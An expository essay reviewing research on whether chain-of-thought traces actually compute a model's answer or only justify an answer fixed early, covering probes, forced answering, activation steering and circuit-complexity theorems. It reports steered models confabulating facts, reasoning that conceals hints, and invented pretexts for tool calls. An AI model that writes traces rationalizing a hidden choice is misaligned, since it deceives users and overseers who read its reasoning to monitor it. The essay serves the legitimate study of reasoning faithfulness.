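# Whether an answer fixed early makes chain-of-thought reasoning decorative

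## What it means for an answer to be fixed before the reasoning ends

Chain-of-thought reasoning is the text, also called a trace, that a large language model writes between a question and its answer. A model asked to price eighteen pens may work out the number of packs, then the cost, then a discount, before giving a total. Traces help models solve problems, and many people read them as a record of how the model got its answer. But researchers can often predict the answer from an unfinished trace, and they disagree about what the remaining text is for. Some think the model has already chosen its answer and is describing that choice, while others think it still relies heavily on the remaining text to work out the answer, at least on hard problems.

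### How a model writes a trace and reads it back

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the list, drawing on the lists of earlier tokens. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The model uses the top layer's activations to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run through the layers is a forward pass, so a trace of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand forward passes.

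Information can get from one pass to later ones through activations or through written tokens. A layer can use activations from earlier tokens only if they come from lower layers, so layer 31 and above can use what layer 30 computed at an earlier token, but the layers below cannot. A written token enters at the bottom of the stack, where every layer can use it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any sufficiently long series of steps, each depending on the one before, has to pass through the text at some point. This limits what a model can do with activations alone, but it is unclear how many ordinary questions come near that limit.

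The first traces came from ordinary models whose users simply asked for them, with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model has had training in the practice, usually by reinforcement learning: it attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the procedure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A template told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward depended on the correctness of the answer and on this format, and the developers put no constraint on what the reasoning contained. (DeepSeek-R1, the better-known successor, went through further stages, partly to make its text more readable.)

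Training of this kind favors text that helps the model reach right answers, which is a reason to expect traces to contribute at least partly to those answers. But the reward doesn't depend on the text being short or accurately describing where the answer came from, so the model can still produce text it doesn't need.

### The measuring tools

**Forced answering** means cutting off a reasoning trace at some point and making the model answer immediately. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the trace after each sentence and asked: "Given all of the above, what's the single, most likely answer?" Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also cut the trace after each sentence, then inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and started the model's answer with "Therefore, the final answer is". Forced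 answering is the only one of these tools that shows what the model would answer at a given moment, but it makes the model answer even if the reasoning has made no progress.

A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations, such as the answer the model will eventually give. The probe in *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes in the activations of all the tokens so far and learns how much weight to give each. A probe doesn't add text or interrupt the reasoning, and it works even before the model writes the first token of the trace. It can show that information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

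A second model, often called a monitor, sees only the text of the partial trace. Boppana and colleagues prompt their monitor to identify the answer the trace has reached, and allow it to reply "N/A" so that it is less likely to solve the problem itself. The monitor provides a baseline for what an attentive reader could know. If a probe predicts the answer long before the monitor can, the reasoning model has information that is not yet in its text.

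**Corruption** changes the content of a trace to see whether the answer changes too. Lanham and colleagues had another model write a mistaken version of one sentence, then let the original model continue from there. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds small random amounts to the numbers and leaves the wording alone. Corruption is the most direct test of whether the content affects the answer. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the altered passage or noticed the mistake and corrected it.

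**Filler tokens** are meaningless text, such as rows of dots, that replaces the written reasoning. The model gets the same number of forward passes but no useful text, which separates the extra computation of a normal trace from its written content. A model may do badly with filler tokens because it never saw such text in training, so failure on this test does not show that computation without written reasoning is impossible.

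### Decodable, settled, decorative

Three different claims are easy to confuse here. The weakest is that a probe can read the answer before the reasoning ends, a stronger one is that the answer is already fixed, and the strongest is that the rest of the reasoning is decorative.

An answer is *decodable* at some point in a trace if an outside method can predict it there from the model's internal state or the text so far. The evidence is a prediction that beats chance on traces not used to develop the method. This evidence can mislead because a model considering several candidates names them one after another, and just before it writes a name, its activations must contain what it needs to write it. A probe that seems to have found the final answer may therefore have found the next word. As a control, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, propose training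 two probes at the same position, one to predict the final answer and the other to predict the candidate the model is about to mention, and comparing them where the final answer and that candidate differ.

An answer is *settled* only if the model would already give it and would keep giving it however the rest of the trace went. A successful probe doesn't establish this, just as people can often predict the winner of a football match at half-time even though the second half could change the result. Forcing the model to answer early can show that it would already give the answer. To test whether it would keep giving it, researchers have to let the model continue. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, they can restart it many times from the same point and count how often it reaches each answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) does this 100 times per sentence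 and treats the model as having converged once more than 98 percent of the restarts give the same response. The restarts cover only continuations the model is likely to write, so they approximate "however the rest of the trace went", but much better than a single forced answer does.

Repeatedly forcing an answer along one trace is a poor substitute for methods that use more compute. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) point out in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* that a forced answer is elicited by the question. The model can give the same placeholder many times while it is still reasoning, in which case the agreement shows only that the answer persists under one wording of the question. A simple check is to reword the question at the same point in the trace.

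Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, distinguish the *commitment*, the chance that an answer forced at a given point would be right, from the *verdict*, the chance that the model will be right if it continues from there to the end. They imagine two traces that each have a verdict of 50 percent, with commitments of 75 and 25 percent. Stopping would raise the chance of a correct answer in the first trace and lower it in the second, but a probe that estimates only the verdict cannot distinguish them. Forced answering alone measures the commitment and not the verdict.

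Reasoning is *decorative* if one could remove or alter it without changing the answer. An answer may settle halfway through a trace because the first half worked it out, in which case only the second half might be decorative. To show that the whole trace is decorative, a researcher has to show that the early text made no difference either, by removing it, corrupting it or replacing it with filler. The text after the settling point needs such tests too, because altering a passage may still change the answer even when deleting it would not.

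The terms researchers use can hide these differences. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning *post-hoc* when a model produces it after its conclusion is certain. Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the answer has stabilized *epiphenomenal*. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when a model is confident of an answer and keeps writing without disclosing it. That definition concerns disclosure, so it could apply to text that the model still uses. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses the same word for every step after the first point at which the model, if forced to answer, answers correctly. None of these terms means that the text is wrong, since even a valid proof can include a long restatement that adds nothing.

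### An invented example

The following example and its numbers are invented. Pens come in packs of three at 2 euros a pack, with 10 percent off the total, and a customer wants eighteen pens. The model reasons in four steps and correctly answers 10.80 euros. A researcher makes the model answer before the reasoning starts and again after each step, and records the probability the model gives 10.80 each time.

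| Point of forced answering | Step the model has just written | Probability of 10.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | (nothing) | 0.30 |
| After step 1 | Eighteen pens make six packs. | 0.35 |
| After step 2 | Six packs cost 12 euros, and 10 percent off leaves 10.80. | 0.90 |
| After step 3 | Check: 10 percent of 12 is 1.20, and 12 minus 1.20 is 10.80. | 0.97 |
| After step 4 | So the pens cost 10.80 euros. | 0.98 |

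Step 2 adds 0.55, by far the largest jump, which makes it what Scalena and colleagues call the commitment boundary. Steps 3 and 4 add 0.07 and 0.01 and look idle. Step 1 looks idle too, since it adds only 0.05, but it probably isn't, because step 2 multiplies the count of six packs from step 1. Step 1 scores low under forced answering because the researcher cuts the trace before the model can use that count. Bogdan and colleagues make a related criticism of the method. Their remedy is to replace the step with a sentence that has a different meaning, let the model continue many times, and see whether the final answers change.

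The boundary depends on the definition. After step 1, the other answers share a probability of 0.65. If none of them has more than 0.35, then 10.80 is already the model's most likely answer, and by the rule in *Drop the Act* every later step is performative, including the one with the jump of 0.55.

The 0.30 at the start also doesn't show how close the model was to an answer. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, distinguish an answer a researcher can force from a partial trace from one the model reaches by continuing freely from the same place. Perhaps nearly every free continuation from the start would end at 10.80. Wang and Zhu take such cases to mean that the model has the answer before it can produce it. That seems to me too hasty as a general inference, because a free continuation also gives the model room to redo steps 1 and 2.

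The 0.90 after step 2 is the probability that the model answers 10.80 if it stops reasoning there. The researcher would need to sample a batch of new continuations from that point to measure how often the model goes on to question the discount and reaches a different answer. The 0.98 at the end was almost guaranteed to be high, because the researcher chose to track 10.80 after seeing that it was this trace's final answer.

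Zhao and colleagues, who call steps with minimal causal effect decorative, would test the check in step 3 twice. They would first keep steps 1 and 2 intact and compare the probability of 10.80 with the original step 3 and with a corrupted one. Suppose it is 0.97 with the original and 0.95 with the corrupted version, a difference of 0.02. They would then corrupt steps 1 and 2 and repeat the comparison. Suppose the probabilities are now 0.70 and 0.10, a difference of 0.60. Their score is the average of the two absolute differences, so step 3 gets 0.31. A check like this is unnecessary when the earlier steps are right but can correct the answer when they are wrong. The probabilities in the table would look the same whether or not it could do this.

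The table also doesn't show what produced the jump at step 2. The model may have needed to write "12" in order to take 10 percent off it, or its activations may have already reached 10.80 and the sentence only put that into words. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) ask more generally whether a model thinks before deciding or decides before thinking.

On the detached-narrator reading, computation in the activations determines the answer early, sometimes before the first word of the trace. The trace is then an account of that choice, and rewriting it would not change the answer.

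The opposing view is that the written tokens serve as the model's working memory. On a problem too long for a single forward pass, the model has no answer to detect until it has written down its intermediate results and read them back. If so, detecting an answer early on an easy question is weak evidence about what the text does on a hard one.

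## The case that the written reasoning is decoration

The evidence for the detached-narrator reading comes mostly from experiments that look inside a model before it has written any of its trace. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, test it as a series of hypotheses about ordinary chat models, and Esakkiraja and colleagues make much the same case for reasoning models. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

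1. The model's activations already contain its final answer before it writes the first word of the trace.
2. Changing the activations in the direction of the opposite answer changes the answer the model gives.
3. When that happens, the model writes a trace that supports the new answer, even if it has to make up facts.
4. The activations therefore determine the answer, and the trace justifies it after the fact.

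The first premise establishes only that the answer can be decoded early, though it may still change. The second adds that the early signal has some influence on the answer. The third concerns the written reasoning. If that reasoning supports whichever answer the researchers steer the model toward, it probably doesn't produce the answer.

Cox and colleagues also give a reason to expect this behavior. A model that is already confident gains little from working out the answer again. If it makes a mistake partway through the trace, it may do better to return to its first answer than to follow the mistake to its conclusion. They call an answer *pre-committed* if the model has determined it before the trace. Neither group claims that all written reasoning is like this. Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude only that reasoning models can encode a choice of action before they deliberate in text.

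### How to build a probe and a steering vector

Cox and colleagues ask a model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about a footballer is plausible. The prompt ends with "Let's think step by step:", and they record the model's activations at the final colon, just before the reasoning begins. They let the model reason and answer 500 training questions, then group the recorded activations by the model's final answer. Subtracting the average "no" activations from the average "yes" activations gives a direction from "no" toward "yes". To predict the answer to a new question, they measure how closely its activations line up with that direction.

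Suppose a layer had only two activations, which average (3, 1) before a "yes" and (1, 2) before a "no". The difference, "yes" minus "no", is (2, −1). Adding it to the "no" average gives the "yes" average. Researchers *steer* a model by adding such a difference, called the steering vector, while the model is running. The formula is h′ = h + αv, where h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. A negative α steers toward "no".

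The usual measure of a probe's accuracy is the AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. A probe that does no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

If the model answers "no" without steering and "yes" with it, the direction can influence the answer, which a probe alone cannot show. A control is necessary because any large disturbance might change some answers. But even with a good control, a changed answer doesn't show when the unsteered model decides. Cox and colleagues add the vector at every token after the prompt, including the final answer, and Esakkiraja and colleagues add it both while the model processes the prompt and while it writes. Neither group changes only the state just before the reasoning trace.

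### What researchers can read before the trace

A tool call is a request that a model sends to other software, such as a weather service. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on the activations of two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, to predict whether they would make one. They used two benchmarks, When2Call, which tests decisions about when to use a tool, and a set of problems from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) in which the available tools may or may not suit the request. Just before the first token of the reasoning trace, the probe's AUC on held-out examples was above 0.95 in three of the four pairings of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the other. The AUC dropped about 5 percent of the way into the trace and was close to 1 by the end. The early prediction agreed with the one at the end of the trace more than 80 percent of the time,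 so up to a fifth of the decisions may have changed along the way.

Cox and colleagues tested five small, non-reasoning models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four tasks. The table gives averages over the five models. The last column is the difference in accuracy between answering with and without a trace.

| Task | AUC before the trace | Accuracy gained from the trace (percentage points) |
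|---|---|---|
| Is this social behavior acceptable? | 0.996 | −0.2 |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | 1.2 |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 0.91 | 9.4 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.75 | 9.7 |

The tasks where the trace helps least are generally the ones where the answer is easiest to predict early. Cox and colleagues infer that on the last task, logical deduction, the models work out the answer during the trace. There are two exceptions to the pattern. The trace helped almost as much on the sports questions as on logical deduction, but the probe did much better on the sports questions. And on logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from its trace, even though its answers were the easiest to predict.

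Other choices can be predicted early too. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) used a probe at the first token of the trace to predict whether four reasoning models would refuse a request, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. A control probe given only the first word was near chance, so the information was in the activations and not in the opening word. For at least 70 percent of prompts, turning reasoning on did not change whether the model usually refused. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions and predicted when a model would switch to the hinted option. A probe on the activations from before the trace did about as well as a monitor that read the whole trace.

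In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of news events. They trained probes to estimate whether a forecast would turn out to be correct, but used forced answering to get the forecast itself. They gave Eternis-Forecaster 32B an empty reasoning section and compared the forced answer with the model's most common answer after reasoning freely. The two matched on 67 percent of the test questions, and on 64 and 56 percent of two further sets. Reasoning hardly changed the model's stated confidence and raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4 percent of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72 percent of the time.

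Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are largely fixed before the reasoning begins. That reasonably describes two-thirds of the questions. The rest are harder to interpret, because this kind of model often gives different forecasts when rerun under the same conditions. They didn't steer the model toward other forecasts, so their results bear on the first premise but not the second.

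Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, reproduced a related failure in the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. Jo told the model that a car wash was 100 meters away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be at the car wash, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. A long reasoning trace rarely helped. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given activations from immediately before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated text.

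This is weaker support for the first premise than it may seem. The reading comes late in the response, and at the start the oracle answered "walk" for only 6 of the 16 runs that went on to recommend walking. It also answered "walk" for five of the six runs that ended with "drive", so the final answer was not always the one the oracle found. Jo describes the activation results as preliminary, and they depend heavily on the wording of the question to the oracle. An open question recovered the answer in 2 of 16 test cases, and a question that named both options recovered it in 11.

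### What steering does to the answer and the trace

Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and used the probe's direction to steer it toward the wrong answer. As a control, they steered with random vectors of the same length at right angles to that direction. The probe's direction flipped more answers than the random vectors in every pairing of model and task, and in most of them by a wide margin. The random vectors also flipped answers, but their flip rate leveled off at around 50 percent, the rate expected from a model guessing between two options. In the abstract of an earlier version, titled *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox and colleagues gave the flip rate for the probe's direction as over 50 percent, while in the current abstract they write only that steering "often" flips answers.

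Esakkiraja and colleagues steered tool-calling decisions in both directions, with 100 examples for each condition. They summarize the flip rates as 7 to 79 percent. The rates at the strongest setting they tried were:

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, reasoning turned off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
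| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, reasoning turned off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The control was a steering vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and it flipped no decisions. The effect therefore seems specific to the tool-calling direction. But steering along that direction is far from reliable. On When2Call, GLM-Z1-9B kept its original decision in at least about four out of five cases.

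In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and steering direction, the examples that steering flipped had longer unsteered traces, on average, than those it didn't. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the unsteered traces averaged 420 tokens where steering induced a tool call and 158 where it failed to. Steering may mostly flip close decisions, in which case a flip is poor evidence that the model had already settled on a decision.

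The evidence for the third premise is the reasoning traces that accompany the flips. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model responds that it can't play music. With steering, its trace includes the same problem but concludes that setting the volume to 100 is the correct action, and the model calls the tool.

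Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered traces and sorted the differences into categories. When steering induced a tool call and the two judges agreed on the category, 156 of 161 traces either invented supporting facts or acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds. When steering prevented a call, only 4 of 88 traces invented support, while 61 showed longer hesitation or wavering between actions and the other 23 argued fluently for the new decision. The task probably explains this difference, since justifying the use of an unsuitable tool takes a pretext, while a doubt is enough to justify holding back. In one steered trace, the model's stated reason for not searching for a hair salon in Pleasanton was that the user hadn't named the state.

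Cox and colleagues found two patterns they had predicted. In *confabulation*, the model makes up a premise from which the wrong answer follows. For example, one steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In *non-entailment*, the model states true premises but draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. One steered model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

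The model's justification doesn't seem to exist before the model writes it. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines models that decide whether to intervene in a situation and name a type of intervention. Where the base model named the wrong type, a probe at the end of the trace matched the named type in 40 percent of cases and the correct type in 20 percent. Before the trace, the probe matched the named type in 26 percent and the correct type in 35 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. One of two further-trained versions may be an exception. The base model's results fit the idea that the model composes its reasons as it writes, rather than copying out a finished explanation that came with any early decision.

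### The decisions are mostly one-step choices

A model could plausibly judge whether a sentence makes sense, or whether a tool suits a request, in a single forward pass, so it isn't surprising that the answer is available before the written reasoning. Forecasting can be just as simple when the prompt includes news articles. The smaller forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied was right 86 to 94 percent of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26 to 33 percent of the time when they didn't. It seems largely to pick the answer out of the articles.

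Results differ on problems whose steps depend on one another. The probes of Cox and colleagues did worst on logical deduction, and *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that the answer was almost never available early on multi-step arithmetic. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compares arithmetic questions with knowledge questions. The experiment added a user's wrong suggestion ("I think the answer is X") to questions that a model called Tulu normally answered correctly. After reinforcement learning, Tulu adopted the suggestion on 90 percent of arithmetic questions when it answered at once, but on only 1 percent when it reasoned first. On knowledge questions, reasoning reduced the rate only from 96 to 65 percent. Mirtaheri and Belkin likewise found that models ignored hints most often on algebra problems.

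A likely explanation is that the steps of a calculation give the model something to check the suggestion against, while a trace about a half-remembered fact may contain little more than the model's first impression. The objection therefore limits the detached-narrator argument, which remains plausible for quick judgments. Some of these judgments matter a good deal, such as whether to take an action or refuse a request, and people may read a trace to find out why the model made them.

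### Steering may work through the text

Steering changes the words of the trace as well as the activations, and the changed words could lead the model to a different answer. The trace would then be part of the cause, and the second premise would give little support to the conclusion.

Cox and colleagues reply by pointing to the non-entailment cases, in which the steered model writes a trace full of correct premises but answers wrongly. If steering worked only through the text, those premises should have led to the correct answer, so steering can bypass the written argument. But the researchers were still adding the vector when the model wrote its final answer, and this may have pushed it toward the wrong option at that point. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the obvious test, stopping steering before the answer begins, for future work.

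Confabulation helps even less in deciding between the two views. If the text produces the answer, we would expect a model that starts from a false premise to reason to the conclusion that follows from it. Steering may have supplied the false premise, and the written reasoning may then have produced the answer.

Several experiments suggest that the text carries part of the effect. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in a small reasoning model and found that both routes matter. Steering changed the decision far more often when the model also rewrote its trace. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers steered Qwen3-4B toward emotions such as sadness while it made economic choices. Steering only the trace shifted the choices about as much as steering both the trace and the answer. This makes it less likely that steering works by pushing on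 the answer at the last moment, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the text, because the model can still use the altered activations from the trace when it answers.

The tool-calling results support the same conclusion. Steering flipped more of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning turned on than with it off, with the largest gap at 62 versus 29 percent. If the trace were only a commentary, adding one shouldn't make the decision easier to change. But a trace also gives the researchers many more tokens at which to apply the vector, which complicates the comparison.

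*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* sets out a rival account, in which an influence that the trace never mentions nudges the model's choices as it reasons. The trace then leaves out something important but still helps produce the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. An early probe might succeed under this account too, by detecting the bias before it has had its effect.

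The steering results may also not extend to reasoning models. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, steering had a negligible effect, even on the anachronism questions, where their probe's AUC was above 0.9. They speculate that the answers of reasoning models depend more on the trace because reinforcement learning has made it useful. Goodfire's *under the hood of a reasoning model* reports that DeepSeek-R1 also did not respond to simple steering at the beginning of its trace. But the steering method could also be the reason for these failures. Esakkiraja and colleagues did flip decisions in two reasoning models by steering, and they left GPT-OSS 20B out of those experiments because its architecture calls for a different technique.

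### Steering may cause the rationalization

The steering in these experiments is strong. The vector is the difference between two average states, so adding it at a strength of 1 already turns one average into the other. Cox and colleagues tried strengths of up to 20, and Esakkiraja and colleagues used up to 12 in most settings and up to 30 in one. Such strong steering probably puts the model in a state far from any that arose in training, so the excuses it writes there may be a poor guide to what it normally does.

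Some of the steered output does look like breakdown. In the experiments of Cox and colleagues, stronger steering produced more responses with no extractable answer. They also had a judge model classify the traces behind the wrong answers. The two patterns they had predicted, confabulation (47 cases) and non-entailment (40), made up less than half of a random sample of 200. Another 108 traces had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, which Cox and colleagues label hallucination. The judge classified the remaining five as sound reasoning, presumably by mistake.

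Cox and colleagues reply that confabulating a trace takes some skill, because the model has to choose a falsehood that will make the later conclusion look justified. Steering with random vectors also had a weaker effect. Together, these points are good evidence that steering didn't just impair the model's reasoning in general, but they don't show that the model would have behaved the same way without steering.

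The better evidence for that comes from models that nobody has steered. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiments, models switched to a hinted option and wrote traces that defended it without mentioning the hint. Jo gave no hint, and Qwen3-8B still produced careful discussions of distance, weather and effort in favor of walking to the car wash. So models do rationalize under ordinary conditions, at least on questions like these. But a rationalizing trace can still be part of how the model reaches its answer. If a model starts out leaning toward "walk" and then lists the advantages of walking, that list may keep it from reaching the right answer.

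## The case that the written reasoning does the computing

The opposing case starts from the fixed number of layers in a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. This limits how many sequential steps the model can carry out in one forward pass. When a problem needs more steps, the model has to store an intermediate result and start another pass from it. Written tokens are the main place to store that result, because they enter the next pass at the first layer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud, whose spoken steps feed back into the reasoning.

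### A chain of eight moves

A coin is in box 1 of a row of five boxes. A *shift* moves the contents of every box one place to the right, except that the contents of box 5 move to box 1. A *swap* exchanges the contents of boxes 1 and 2. The task is to find where the coin is after eight of these moves.

| Move | swap | shift | shift | swap | shift | shift | swap | shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
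| Coin's box afterwards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The order of the moves matters, so counting the moves of each kind isn't enough. From box 1, a shift followed by a swap returns the coin to box 1, while a swap followed by a shift takes it to box 3.

Suppose a model has three layers and each layer can apply one move. If the model has to answer at once, it can work out that the coin is in box 4 after three moves, but it has no layers left for the other five. If it writes down the coin's box after each move, each pass only has to read the last number and apply one more move. Writing eight numbers takes eight passes, so the calculation can run through 24 layers in sequence instead of three. The same three layers could track a thousand moves if the model wrote a thousand numbers.

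The model can work faster, though, by combining moves before it knows where the coin is. A swap followed by a shift, for example, always sends box 1 to box 3, box 2 to itself, box 3 to box 4, box 4 to box 5 and box 5 to box 1. One layer could combine all four pairs at once, the next could combine the pairs into two groups of four, and the third could combine those into a single rearrangement, which sends box 1 to box 3. That takes three rounds instead of eight, and a thousand moves would take only ten. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of moves, so a fixed number of layers is eventually too few. Nobody knows for certain whether a better method avoids this growth, and most of the formal results assume that none does.

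### What the theorems say

The theorems compare a transformer to a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from its input to its output. Its size, the number of gates, may grow with the input length n, but no faster than some fixed power of n. Three classes of problems matter here:

- **AC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate can take any number of inputs.
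- **TC⁰** also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These let a circuit count.
- **NC¹** allows only gates with at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of n, as in the pairing method above.

Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If constant-depth circuits could solve this problem, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they are different.

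Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, using whole numbers modulo a prime. They proved that if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a transformer of any fixed depth and polynomial width that answers without writing out steps must fail on some inputs once the problems are long enough. If it writes out a solution, five layers are enough for the expressions and four for the equations, whatever the length. They attribute this to each written token being fed back as input, which makes the "effective depth" proportional to the length of the written solution.

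Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how much a trace adds depends on its length. With a trace about as long as the input, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. This is enough to solve the coin problem. With a trace whose length is polynomial in the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A trace that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, and they found no concrete problem where it would help.

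Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* why a trace of logarithmic length adds little computing power. Such a trace has only polynomially many possible versions, and a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel. They also proved that a transformer writing T tokens can compute anything a circuit with T gates can. Each token records the output of one gate, so later passes can look it up instead of recomputing it.

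These theorems prove more about what models can't do than about what they can. The limits on answering at once apply to every transformer of the stated kind, however it is trained. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them, and Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also needs small changes to the standard attention and normalization. Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on several tasks. When composing permutations of five objects, models without a trace mostly stayed near 20 percent accuracy, which is what guessing among five options would give. Other models learned to predict every intermediate result during training but could not read those results back when answering. They did better than models trained only on the final answer, but much worse than models that wrote a trace, especially when they had few layers. So at least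 part of the trace's benefit came from reading the results back rather than from the extra training signal.

### From the worst case to the average case

The three sets of theorems are all limited to the worst case. They show that a model that writes no trace fails on some inputs, but it might still succeed on almost all the inputs that anyone would give it.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this objection for one family of problems. It defines a task's *ceiling* as the best average accuracy that shallow circuits can reach on it. A transformer that runs a fixed number of forward passes is a shallow circuit, so it can't exceed the ceiling. The paper uses the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. A model is given a long random sequence of these and must output their combined effect. If a slightly stronger form of TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ holds,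 the ceiling for long sequences is practically 1 in 60, no better than guessing.

The proof disguises a given sequence as a random one by adding a random rearrangement at the end of each move and undoing it at the start of the next, so that the added rearrangements cancel except at the two ends. If some shallow circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random sequences, one could run it on many disguised copies of any sequence, remove the disguise from each result and recover the correct answer from the pattern of results. This would solve every sequence, including the hardest, which contradicts the assumption.

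The small transformers that He and colleagues trained behaved as the theorem predicts. With a trace, they solved problems of every length up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the finished trace with unrelated text, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent; guessing would score 1.7 percent.

### Which assumptions still stand

The results depend on how precisely the model stores its numbers and, in most cases, on an unproved conjecture. "Logarithmic" precision means the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to count positions in the input. "Constant" precision means the number of bits stays the same however long the input is.

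| Result | Precision | Limit when the model answers at once | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | logarithmic | fails on some arithmetic expressions and linear systems | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | logarithmic | can't simulate every finite automaton | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Li and colleagues, on five-object permutations | logarithmic, without exponents | fails on some sequences | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
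| Li and colleagues, on simpler hardware | constant | stays within AC⁰ | none |
| He and colleagues | logarithmic | no better than guessing on long random sequences | a slightly stronger form of TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |

None of the theorems above uses the exponential time hypothesis, which said, roughly, that for some problems no method is much faster than trying every possible answer. AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026, and a computer checked OpenAI's proof. Hundreds of studies had relied on the hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. The hypothesis concerns the total time a computation takes, while TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ concerns how far gates working in parallel can replace sequential steps.

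As of early December 2026, nobody has proved or refuted TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. Recent results on circuits have mostly leaned toward showing that problems are hard, as the theorems assume. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) describes new lower bounds on the size of very shallow circuits without majority gates. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, two researchers noticed an argument in an OpenAI preprint that general circuits need slightly more than a linear number of gates to find a duplicate in a list. Specialists have yet to confirm that argument, and even if it holds, it is far from showing that constant-depth circuits of every polynomial size fail on some problem in NC¹.

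If TC⁰ and NC¹ were equal, a transformer of some fixed depth could in principle follow the coin through any number of moves without writing. The argument's best examples would no longer work, but some of the argument would still hold. The constant-precision result doesn't depend on a conjecture, because AC⁰ circuits provably can't tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. At logarithmic precision, a trace would still add power as long as polynomial-size circuits can solve some problem outside TC⁰, which is a weaker assumption than TC⁰ and NC¹ being different.

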